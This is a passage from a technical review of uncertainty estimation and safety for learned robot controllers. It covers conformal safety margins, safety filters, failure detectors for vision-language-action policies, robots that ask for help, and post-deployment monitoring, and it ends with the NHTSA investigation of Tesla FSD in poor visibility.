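$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$$

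where $\gamma$ is the largest share of the remaining safety that the robot may use up in one step. With noise, the predicted left-hand side has to exceed the right-hand side by a conformal margin $q$. Take a robot 0.5 m from a wall, with $h$ equal to the distance, $\gamma = 0.2$ and steps of 0.1 s. It may approach by 0.1 m in the next step, so its speed limit is 1 m/s. A margin of 0.04 m lowers the limit to 0.6 m/s.

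Zhou and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot and a quadrotor that had to pass an obstacle, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise. Without a margin, the wheeled robot completed no runs safely, and the quadrotor completed 40–45% safely. With conformal margins, both robots were safe in every run. The robots could pass closer to the obstacle when the interval width varied with their state than when it was fixed.

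The baseline without a margin ignored noise, so its collisions are unsurprising. A hand-tuned fixed margin would have been a harder test. With the state-dependent intervals, the wheeled robot cleared an obstacle of radius 1 by only about 0.003 to 0.006 at its closest, while the uniform noise could move it by up to 0.02 in each direction in a single step.

The guarantee has the same limits as the adaptive update described earlier. It requires the true value after each step and controls only the long-run miss rate. If a series of misses makes the interval infinite, no action satisfies the constraint, so the robot needs a separate fallback.

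Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply conformal margins to a *world model*. This is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the world model on recorded images and actions.
2. Measure its prediction errors on held-out transitions, and use conformal prediction to bound them.
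3. Train a classifier to recognise latent states that break a safety rule, and use conformal prediction to set a cautious threshold.
4. Compute a tube around the planned path that contains every latent state the bounded errors could lead to, allowing for the controller's corrections along the way.
5. Accept a plan only if the whole tube is safe and lies in the region that the calibration data cover.

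Step 2 limits the total risk over $T$ time steps to $\delta$ by allowing a miss rate of $\delta/T$ at each time step. For a total risk of 0.1% over 20 time steps, the allowed miss rate is 0.005% per time step, and a finite bound needs at least 19,999 held-out transitions.

The table gives results from two simulated tasks, each with 35 starting points and goals. In the first, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle. In the second, an arm moved a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm.

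| Planner | Rope: no violation | Rope: safe and reached goal | Cube: no violation | Cube: safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 54% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety rule, no error margins | 69% | 61% | 31% | 28% |
| Safety rule with conformal margins | 100% | 89% | 94% | 94% |

This comparison is more informative than the one with a noise-blind baseline, because the second planner had the same world model and safety rule. The margins accounted for much of the difference, although on a third, easier task the planner without them was safe in every run. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope, but they used the planner without a safety rule or margins, so the safety results come only from simulation. Each rope plan took 0.65 s on a fast graphics card, which may be fast enough for a slow arm but not for a car.

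The proof assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which could be false if the camera position changes. It also assumes that the tube, calculated using a linear approximation of the network, covers the real deviations. This could be false if the system deviates far from the plan. The tube's guarantee applies to latent states, so physical safety still depends on the classifier detecting violations.

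### Safety filters

A **safety filter** is an independent check that stands between any controller and the motors, and overrides commands that it classifies as unsafe. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the command as little as possible:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u_{task}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

In the example of the robot near the wall, a command to approach at 2 m/s would become 0.6 m/s.

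Other filters use *reachability*, which measures how close the robot will come to failure if it takes the best possible actions from now on. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from a wall, its safety value is −2 m and a crash is unavoidable. The filter has to switch to the braking controller before the value falls below zero. For a robot with cameras and many joints, nobody can compute these values exactly, so researchers train networks to approximate them.

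A neural network can be badly wrong about dangers missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated car's world model without data from inside a forbidden area. When they simulated driving into the area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A safety filter trained on these predictions would let the car drive in.

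One safety filter trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement among its members as a failure. The filter then steers the robot away from both known dangers and situations that the model cannot predict. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold from familiar recordings. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not limit how many dangers the filter misses.

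Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also avoids disagreement between predicted distributions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
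| Also avoids variance between predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the disagreement measure cut failures from 30% to 20%, which is useful but far from safe. On a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with the filter that accounted for uncertainty than with the one that ignored it. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its camera images. The team states that it has no guarantee for the complete system.

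Huriot and colleagues adjust the filter's threshold during operation and leave the learned safety values unchanged. When a safety value proves too optimistic, the filter starts to override the controller more readily. In a simulated driving task, the car spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with an adaptive one. However, the experiment used the same learned values to count unsafe steps, so it did not show how many collisions the filter prevented. If those values are wrong in the same way before and after a step, the method does not detect the error and the threshold does not adjust for it.

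### When wide margins stop the robot

Suppose the warehouse robot is 0.6 m wide and comes to a doorway 1.2 m wide. With a margin of 0.31 m on each side, it needs 1.22 m, so the planner finds no permitted path. The robot stops, even though it could almost certainly drive through. Longer predictions make this worse. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the standard deviation after 25 steps is 0.5 m and the margin on each side grows to 1.55 m.

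The planner can account for the robot's future corrections. If the controller removes half of any deviation at each step, the standard deviation in this example never exceeds 0.12 m and the margin stays below 0.36 m. Nath and colleagues' tubes use this effect.

Choosing a better uncertainty measure also helps. In Seo and colleagues' block task, the filter based on the variance between means had slightly fewer failures than the filter based on the other disagreement measure, but it left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8%. They attribute the difference to noise in the data, which they argue inflates the variance between means, even though the law of total variance assigns that term to model uncertainty.

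The robot can also use smaller margins if it collects more data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that keeps the robot away from failures and from regions where an ensemble is uncertain. The robot explores under this filter, the new data improve the ensemble, and the next filter is less restrictive. On two simulated tasks, this reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with three other learning methods. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, the robot eventually reached a goal far from its initial data. Performance soon stopped improving on a walking task with 17 state variables, and Eisele and colleagues describe exploration in such large spaces as a limitation.

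In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) show that a robot with a plan for stopping can keep a wide safety margin with little loss of tracking performance. Their controller for a robot arm uses a network to estimate the highest speed from which the arm can still stop safely, then lowers that estimate by a chosen percentage as a margin. If the controller can't keep a later part of its plan within this limit, the arm follows a path to a safe stop and then restarts the task. In 400 simulations for each setting, one version failed less than 2% of the time with reductions above 30%. For the controllers that used the learned limit, larger reductions raised the tracking cost only from about 15% to 18% above the optimum.

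These replies only partly answer the objection. In Huriot and colleagues' driving task, the car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run without a filter and 1.2 with the adaptive filter. A delivery company might reasonably reject a robot whose output fell by about four-fifths. The fixed threshold did no better, so most of the loss came from using a filter at all.

### When the controller changes its own data

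A controller that reacts to an uncertainty estimate changes the mix of data the network receives, so that mix no longer matches the data used to calibrate the estimate. Suppose a car's prediction intervals miss the true value in 1% of clear frames and 20% of foggy ones, and 5% of the calibration frames are foggy. The overall miss rate is 1.95%. If the car halves its speed in fog, it spends twice as long there, so foggy frames rise to 9.5% of the total and the miss rate rises to 2.8%. Slowing down was sensible, but the 1.95% figure no longer holds, even though the network hasn't changed.

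Choosing between plans creates a different bias. Suppose ten routes have the same true clearance, and each estimate has an independent, zero-mean normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The planner chooses the route with the highest estimated clearance, which is the one with the largest overestimate. The chance that this overestimate exceeds 0.31 m is about 1%, ten times the intended risk of 0.1%.

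Engineers can collect new calibration data with the controller running, but any change to the margins changes the robot's behaviour again, so they may have to recalibrate several times. Nath and colleagues calibrate on randomised runs and keep the planner inside the region those runs cover, which makes the calibration and deployment data more alike but not exchangeable. Adaptive conformal methods bound the long-run average miscoverage rate even when the robot's own actions shape the data.

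Tokmak and colleagues' tube addresses the second bias by covering all control settings at once, so choosing the most promising setting does not make the bound less reliable. The confidence margins of a Gaussian process can have the same property. Both depend on assumptions about the unknown function that are harder to check than a miss rate.

### Control without probabilities

Worst-case robust control avoids these problems by replacing the distribution with a bound. If the distance error never exceeds 0.4 m, a margin of 0.4 m is safe at every moment, regardless of how the errors are related or which route the planner chooses. In their account of reachability, Lunardi and colleagues explain that engineers can treat the problem as a game for moving robots. One player controls the robot, and the other chooses the most harmful disturbance within the bound. A state is safe if the first player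 can always avoid failure from there.

Safety constraints can make a controller more cautious and worsen its tracking. In Lunardi and colleagues' comparison, one controller had to be able to bring the arm to rest by the end of every short plan. It never failed, but its tracking cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, about twice the excess of the controllers with a learned limit. The learned limit was not exact, however. In about 1% of test states near its boundary, the computer found no way to keep the arm inside the limit.

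Worst-case guarantees also depend on the model. In one study, failures increased when the researchers changed the masses of a simulated arm's links, and they had to add margins by hand. In a test of one version on hardware, a six-jointed arm followed a box in a person's hand while staying clear of obstacles and within its joint limits.

A worst-case bound is a good choice for quantities with a known limit, such as a motor's force, but the error of a neural network that processes camera images has no such limit. Nath and colleagues' design combines statistical and worst-case approaches. It uses conformal prediction to derive a bound from measured errors, and the planner then treats every error within that bound as possible, regardless of how likely it is.

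## Detecting failures of general-purpose robot policies

A robot arm told to put a cup in a box can stay clear of every obstacle and still close its gripper on empty air, so a safety margin cannot show whether the arm is doing its job. Many newer arms take such instructions through a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A VLA model is one kind of *policy*, the part of a robot's software that chooses the next action. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of the same name, puts the success rates of VLA models at 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones. Failure on new tasks is therefore common enough that the robot needs to detect when an attempt is going wrong.

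### What the policies output

Some VLA models produce movements the way a language model produces words. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion weights, describes each action with seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability. The robot executes the action given by the most likely bins, and engineers can use the probabilities of those bins as a confidence score.

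Other models, such as π0 and π0.5, use *flow matching*. They start from random numbers and shift them in small steps until the numbers form an action, usually a chunk of ten or more successive movements. The network computes a *velocity field*, which gives the direction and size of each shift. Different random numbers lead to different movements, and the model returns no probability for any of them.

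Engineers can sample several movements from a policy and measure their variance, but the variance can be large even when every movement is correct. Suppose a cup stands behind a box, and half the sampled movements pass 20 cm to the left of the box and half 20 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 20 cm, although every movement would reach the cup. The variance can also be small when the policy is wrong, because a policy that has memorised one position may repeat the same mistake in every sample. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows a simulated arm that picks up a bowl correctly and then sets it down where the plate used to be.

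The variance still helps somewhat to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. *SAFE* compared signals by their AUC, which here is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. On new tasks in two simulated settings, the variance of ten sampled actions had an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best measure based on bin probabilities.

### Confidence in an action and confidence in the task

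*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) explains why the probability a policy assigns to an action doesn't measure how likely the task is to succeed. For example, while an arm moves with nothing in its gripper, it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people demonstrating the task opened and closed it at random, the policy will give each option a probability of about 50%, even when the task is certain to succeed.

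*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Zollo and Zemel, tests how well action confidence predicts success. They ran versions of OpenVLA on three sets of ten tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with 500 runs per set. They measured confidence before the first movement by averaging the probabilities of the seven chosen action bins. They then repeated this with 20 rewordings of the instruction, such as "lift" for "pick up", and averaged the results.

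The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better for both. The last column is the Brier score for always predicting the overall success rate $p$. This score equals $p(1-p)$.

| Task set | Success rate | ECE, one wording | ECE, 20 wordings | Brier, one wording | Brier, 20 wordings | Brier, constant guess |
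|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

The rewordings cut the ECE by 24% to 41%. But the constant guess has a better Brier score on two of the three sets and almost the same score on the third. So this confidence, measured before the arm moves, is of very little use for predicting which runs will fail.

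Calibration improved until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot make the safe first part of its movement, before it touches anything, and then deciding whether to continue. This is sensible, although they measured "halfway" from the final length of each run, which a robot does not know in advance. The ECE also differed by up to a factor of five between the seven numbers that make up each action. Recalibrating each number separately lowered the overall ECE by more than 20% in some cases.

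### Predicting success during a run

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate predictor to estimate the chance of success at every moment of a run. Let $h_t$ be everything recorded up to time $t$, $f(h_t)$ the predicted chance of success, and $y$ the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). They score the prediction by the expected value of $(f(h_t)-y)^2$, a Brier score for each moment. This score is lowest when the prediction equals the true chance of success given $h_t$. If 80% of runs succeed from a certain point, predicting 0.8 there scores 0.16 on average, and predicting 0.9 scores 0.17.

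Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity. A policy's *value function* is the total reward it can expect from a given point onwards. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the value is the chance of success, so methods for learning value functions can also calibrate confidence over time. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use one called temporal-difference learning, which minimises

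$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2$$

Temporal-difference learning trains a model to predict the chance of success by matching its last prediction to the outcome and each earlier prediction to the one that follows it. The usual alternative compares every prediction with the outcome of its own run. If an arm grips a cup badly but succeeds by luck, that method treats the bad grip as a sign of success. Temporal-difference learning compares the prediction before the grip with the prediction after it, which also reflects runs in which a similar grip failed.

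The tests used recordings from a real Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. On tasks left out of training, the new loss improved the Brier score of one version of the SAFE detector from 0.288 to 0.215 and its AUC from 0.57 to 0.68. A constant guess of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 on this data, so by that measure the original was worse than guessing and the new version only moderately better. A predictor that used only the policy's output probabilities had a Brier score of 0.228. Such a predictor is useful when a supplier does not give access to the model's internals.

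The gains depended on the design of the predictor, which in the version above has a memory of earlier steps. In a version without memory, the temporal-difference loss gave a lower AUC on new tasks than the usual loss in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A predictor trained on LIBERO also failed to transfer to another robot, a real WidowX arm, where it had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, and a Brier score of 0.413.

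### Disagreement between copies of a policy

Ensembles can separate a free choice between good movements from a lack of knowledge, if engineers compare the right quantity. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocity fields of a small ensemble instead of its sampled actions. If every member allows both ways around the box, their fields agree and the score is close to zero, however widely the movements scatter. For two members with fields $u^1$ and $u^2$, they prove that the distributions of actions $p^1$ and $p^2$ differ by

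$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathrm{E}\big\|u^1_s - u^2_s\big\|^2\,ds$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (a finished action), and the average is over partly formed actions from the first member. The weight $s/(1-s)$ is 1 at the midpoint and 9 at $s = 0.9$, so differences near the end count most. The uncertainty score averages an estimate of this quantity over all pairs of members.

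The score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Römer and colleagues also used it to choose which new demonstrations to collect. With the same number of demonstrations, average success on three real tasks was 47% with this method and 39% without it. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, also from 2026, reports that the field of a single trained model already contains a useful uncertainty signal, which could remove the need for an ensemble.

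Lee and Har make four copies of one large model, rather than training several, and add small random changes to some of each copy's weights. They then give the original and the copies the same starting noise and measure how much the resulting actions differ. If the training data firmly determine the right action, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the model's action.

The method is described as training-free, but engineers need labelled failures to choose the size of the random changes. The best size was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm. At 0.3, the AUC on the real arm fell to 0.40, worse than chance. The amount of "model uncertainty" therefore depends on a setting the engineer picks, as it does with Monte Carlo dropout.

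### Unfamiliar scenes and internal features

A policy's internal features can show that a scene is unfamiliar, but the robot may still succeed, since a VLA model is supposed to handle new objects. FIPER, a 2025 method by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, therefore combines a novelty score with the entropy of sampled hand positions. The novelty score is the error of a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on features from successful runs. This error is larger on unfamiliar features. An alarm that required both scores to be high would not go off for a new tablecloth that leaves the movements unchanged, or for a free choice between two routes in a familiar scene. But it would also miss failures in which the sampled positions agree on the wrong movement.

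Lee and Har tested FIPER's two signals separately, along with three others. The simulated tests covered 6,000 runs with changes to the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. The real test had 50 runs with a black cup instead of the green one used in training, and 20 of those runs failed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The last column shows how far into a real run the alarm came, on average, when it caught a failure.

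| Signal | AUC, simulated | Balanced accuracy, simulated | AUC, real | Balanced accuracy, real | Alarm time, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar features | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 51% |
| FIPER's novelty score | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 60% |
| FIPER's action entropy | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 33% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Altered weights | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 51% |

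Altering the weights gave the best averages in simulation, but the novelty score was clearly better on the real arm. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. With the same balanced accuracy on the real arm, altering the weights could have caught 13 of the 20 failures with no false alarms, or 19 of them with 9 false alarms in 30 successful runs.

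*SAFE* uses internal features more directly, training a small network to recognise failure from the features just before the policy's output. The training data are complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. Features from failing runs of different tasks tended to lie close together, which suggests that a detector trained on some tasks could work on others. Across four simulated settings, the two versions of the detector had an average AUC of 0.81–0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77–0.78 on new ones. In one setting, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures only unfamiliarity, fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones, compared with 0.85 for the better SAFE version. However, SAFE performed best on new tasks in only two of the four settings. With π0, the variance of sampled actions did slightly better.

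Collecting failed runs is expensive and can damage a robot. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer of them because it learns mainly from successful demonstrations. It gives every recorded moment a random list of labels, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the labels from the policy's features. If $n$ similar moments occur in the data, the best prediction is the average of their labels, and its expected square is $1/n$. This square is the score, so a moment similar to 100 successful ones scores about 0.01, and one with a single match scores about 1. A final step uses labelled successes and failures to fit only two numbers, which convert the score into a probability of success.

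In simulation with π0.5, this method had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier trained on labelled runs. It took about 65 ms per estimate with an OpenVLA model, whereas Zollo and Zemel's rewording method took 713 ms. The evidence from real robots is much weaker. In 151 runs on three tasks, Huang and colleagues report Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. On each task, the method did no better than constantly guessing the robot's success rate, which would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

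### Brief spikes in a long run

Many failures come from one short mistake, such as a missed grasp, in a run that otherwise goes smoothly. Averaging uncertainty over the whole run can hide the brief rise at that moment, a problem that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the "averaging trap" in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. Suppose a failing run has an entropy of 1 for 360 steps and 3 for 40 steps. Its average is 1.2, so it would look more certain than a successful run with a steady entropy of 1.3.

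Scoring a run by its highest single entropy value does not solve the problem, because successful runs also have momentary spikes. Tang and colleagues found that this score did even worse than the average. Their method averages the entropy over short windows and uses the highest window average as the run's score. With a window of 70 steps, the failing run in the example scores 2.1. The successful run would score less than 1.4 even if one of its steps jumped to 5.

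On ten long LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, the plain average had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Using the highest window instead raised the AUC to 0.70, and windows of about 50–90 steps (2.5–4.5 seconds) worked best. Giving extra weight to moments when the arm reversed direction raised it to 0.74, and tuning all the settings, including the weights of the seven action numbers, raised it to 0.84. When the settings were tuned on another set of tasks, the AUC was 0.72.

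Tang and colleagues argue that a shaking arm is a sign of trouble, but their tuning results only partly support this. On two of the four task sets, the tuned settings put almost all the weight on moments of steady motion. Run length may also explain some of the improvement. LIBERO stops a successful run as soon as the task is complete but lets a failing one continue to the time limit, so a failing run has more windows in which a high value can occur. When computing AUC, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest.

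### Setting the alarm threshold

A score that is normal late in a run may be a warning sign early on. One version of SAFE adds up its outputs over time, so its score rises even in successful runs, and no constant threshold would suit both the beginning and the end. *SAFE* therefore uses a form of conformal prediction that treats a whole run as one case. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average score of successful runs at each time $t$, and call it $\mu_t$.
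2. For each held-out successful run, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds $\mu_t$, relative to the usual spread at that time.
3. Sort these values and take the conformal quantile. With 50 runs and a false-alarm limit of 5%, this is the 49th smallest.
4. Multiply the quantile by the usual spread at each time to get a width $h_t$, and raise the alarm if a new run's score exceeds $\mu_t + h_t$.

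If the new run is exchangeable with the held-out runs, a successful run has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm at any point. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, and the limit may not hold on new tasks because the held-out runs come from familiar ones.

Lee and Har chose a constant threshold instead, because a robot may work faster or more slowly in new conditions, so that step 100 of a new run no longer corresponds to step 100 of earlier runs. They set the threshold from the highest score in each of 50 successful runs per task set and kept it when conditions changed. When they moved the objects in one task set, balanced accuracy was only 0.61 (chance is 0.5).

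An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the failure. On Lee and Har's real arm, a run lasted at most 35 planning rounds of 16 actions, or about 19 seconds if the arm executed 30 actions a second. An alarm halfway through a run of that length would leave about nine seconds before the run ended, but the arm may already have dropped the cup when the alarm came.

### Handing over control

The simplest way to use an alarm is to let an expert take over briefly. Huang and colleagues simulated this on 300 LIBERO runs, with a stronger policy acting as the expert for up to four action chunks. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of runs. When it got help in the 30 runs (10%) with the lowest confidence, success rose to 94.7%, or 18 more successful runs. Helping in a similar number of randomly chosen runs gave 89.7%.

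More help did not always raise the success rate. Using the confidence signal to call the expert in 30% of runs gave a 92.0% success rate, while a timer that called the expert at a fixed moment reached 94.0% with help in 27% of runs. The experiment also selected the runs to help after ranking complete recordings, which a robot cannot do during operation.

### Turning doubt into a question

A robot can fail because an instruction is unclear, even when it has the skill to do the task. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), addresses this problem. A language model lists possible next steps as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction sets a threshold, and the robot keeps every option above it. The robot carries out the option if only one is left, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

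Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in a bin", and the model assigns a probability of 50% to the left bin, 38% to the right bin and 12% to leaving the cup on the table. If conformal prediction sets the threshold at 30%, both bins remain as options, so the robot asks which one the person means. Without conformal prediction, an overconfident robot would pick a bin without asking.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their method also checks whether the policy can do the task:

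1. The policy proposes ten movement sequences.
2. A world model predicts the result of each one as video, and a vision-language model describes it in words.
3. A vision-language model gives a probability to each distinct result and to "none of the above".
4. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of options.
5. If the set contains only one result, the robot acts. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide the arm, and later trains on the correction.

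KnowNo's calibration ensures that the set usually contains at least one acceptable option. Yuan and colleagues require the set to contain every acceptable option, so that the robot does not guess between two bins when the person might want either. They calibrated on 80 scene-instruction pairs, with a target of 85%.

The table shows results for a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The policy alone succeeded in 35% of runs with each type of instruction. "Asked for help" means the robot requested help instead of completing the task.

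| Version | Instruction | Succeeded | Asked for help when needed | Asked needlessly | Acted and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated choice | Clear | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Uncalibrated choice | Ambiguous | 50% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | Clear | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Calibrated, with questions | Ambiguous | 65% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| After training on corrections | Clear | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
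| After training on corrections | Ambiguous | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When instructions were ambiguous, calibration and letting the robot ask questions cut failed actions from 40% to 10%. Training on the corrections then raised the success rate from 65% to 80%, but failed actions also rose, from 10% to 20% (two runs in 20 to four), and the robot no longer asked for help in any of them. With so few runs, this increase could be chance. If it is real, a team would have to decide whether three more successes are worth two more failed actions. That depends on how much harm a failure could do, which is greater with a pan of hot oil than with a plastic cup.

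The method also required less human effort than one in which disagreement within an ensemble about the next action triggered a request for help. People intervened in 6% of steps on the cup task, compared with 16% for the ensemble method. On a task that involved inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5% and 26%. The ensemble method may have led to more interventions because it also responded to harmless variation between good movements. However, these figures count each question as a single step, which understates the burden of interrupting someone.

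Yuan and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the predicted videos and their descriptions are correct. If the world model wrongly shows the block sliding into the hole, the robot may act without asking. The success rate on the block task was below the 85% target, which they attribute to the world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact between objects.

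## Checking the system after deployment

Yuan and colleagues used 80 recorded examples to set the threshold at which their robot arm asks a question. A year later, the arm might have a scratched lens, new software and different cups to handle, and the threshold might no longer suit it. To find out, engineers have to record what the robot does in service and compare it with what they predicted from the tests.

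### What to record

In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asked Tesla about software meant to warn drivers when the car's cameras have poor visibility. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a legal demand in a defect investigation, but any robotics team could use its questions as a checklist. NHTSA asked for the confidence threshold for each alert, the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the distance driven each month in each driving mode. It also asked how long each stage of a warning takes, from when fog or glare appears to when the driver has control.

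Suppose the software needs 2 seconds to recognise the fog, another 0.5 seconds to alert the driver and 1 more second to hand over control. At 30 m/s, the car travels 105 m in that time. A log that starts with the alert would leave out the first 75 m.

| What to record | What it helps engineers find out |
|---|---|
| Every alarm, with its score, threshold and software version | How many alarms are real, and whether an update changed this |
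| Failures without an alarm | What share of failures the monitor misses |
| Times of the first sign of trouble, the alarm, the response and the outcome | Whether alarms come early enough |
| Help requests, waiting times, and where the robot waited | Whether the operators can keep up |
| Brightness, weather, location, and distance from the training features | Whether the input has changed |
| Hours and distance in each condition | Failure rates, not just numbers of failures |

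Missed failures are the hardest to record, because no alarm marks them. Crashes, hard braking or disagreement with another sensor reveal some of them. To estimate the rest, engineers have to label a random sample of recordings without alarms. For example, a fleet might log 100 alarms in a month, 60 of them real, along with 10,000 stretches of driving without an alarm. If reviewers label 500 of those stretches and find two failures, this would suggest about 40 missed failures in total, so the monitor would be catching about 60% of failures. Because the sample contains only two failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 5 missed failures to about 144. The monitor might be catching anywhere from 29% to 93% of failures.

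### When to recalibrate and when to withdraw

Changes in the input give the earliest sign of trouble, because engineers can measure them without labels. Suppose 1% of calibration images lay beyond a certain distance from the training features, but 5% of images from a new suburb do. The team should then label some recordings from that suburb to check how well the network works there. It may still work well, and a normal distance doesn't prove that it does.

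With labelled cases, the team can test calibration directly. Suppose the system's prediction intervals should miss the true value 10% of the time, and the team checks 100 independent cases a week and recalibrates if it finds 18 or more misses. A well-calibrated system will reach that threshold in about 1% of weeks, and a system whose miss rate has doubled will reach it in about 73%. Over a year, a well-calibrated system has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm, which is tolerable if an alarm leads to an afternoon of recalibration, but not if it grounds the fleet. The team should also recalibrate before releasing any change to the network or the camera, because the stored errors came from a different system.

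Recalibration changes only the size of the uncertainty estimates. It cannot help if wrong answers no longer get higher uncertainty than right ones, or if the alarm comes too late for the robot to respond. In either case, the team has to withdraw the function, at least in the conditions where it fails, such as fog.

For dangerous failures, waiting for statistical evidence takes too long. Even a system that averages one such failure every 10,000 hours has about an 8% chance of three or more in that period. One serious failure without an alarm should therefore be enough to restrict the system until engineers can explain the failure. Whatever the law requires, these limits are best written down before service begins, since a company that earns money from its fleet has a reason to relax them later.

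Three cases from public roads show how this can go wrong. They can show that a safeguard failed at least once, and often at which step. The public records don't identify which uncertainty method, if any, the software used, so the cases can't show that one estimator is better than another or that a better one would have prevented the harm. They also can't be used to calculate failure rates, because crashes that a warning prevented don't appear in crash reports.

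### Warnings that came too late: Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it added a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD crashes in reduced visibility in October 2024. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded this on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and one death. In the crashes that NHTSA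 reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

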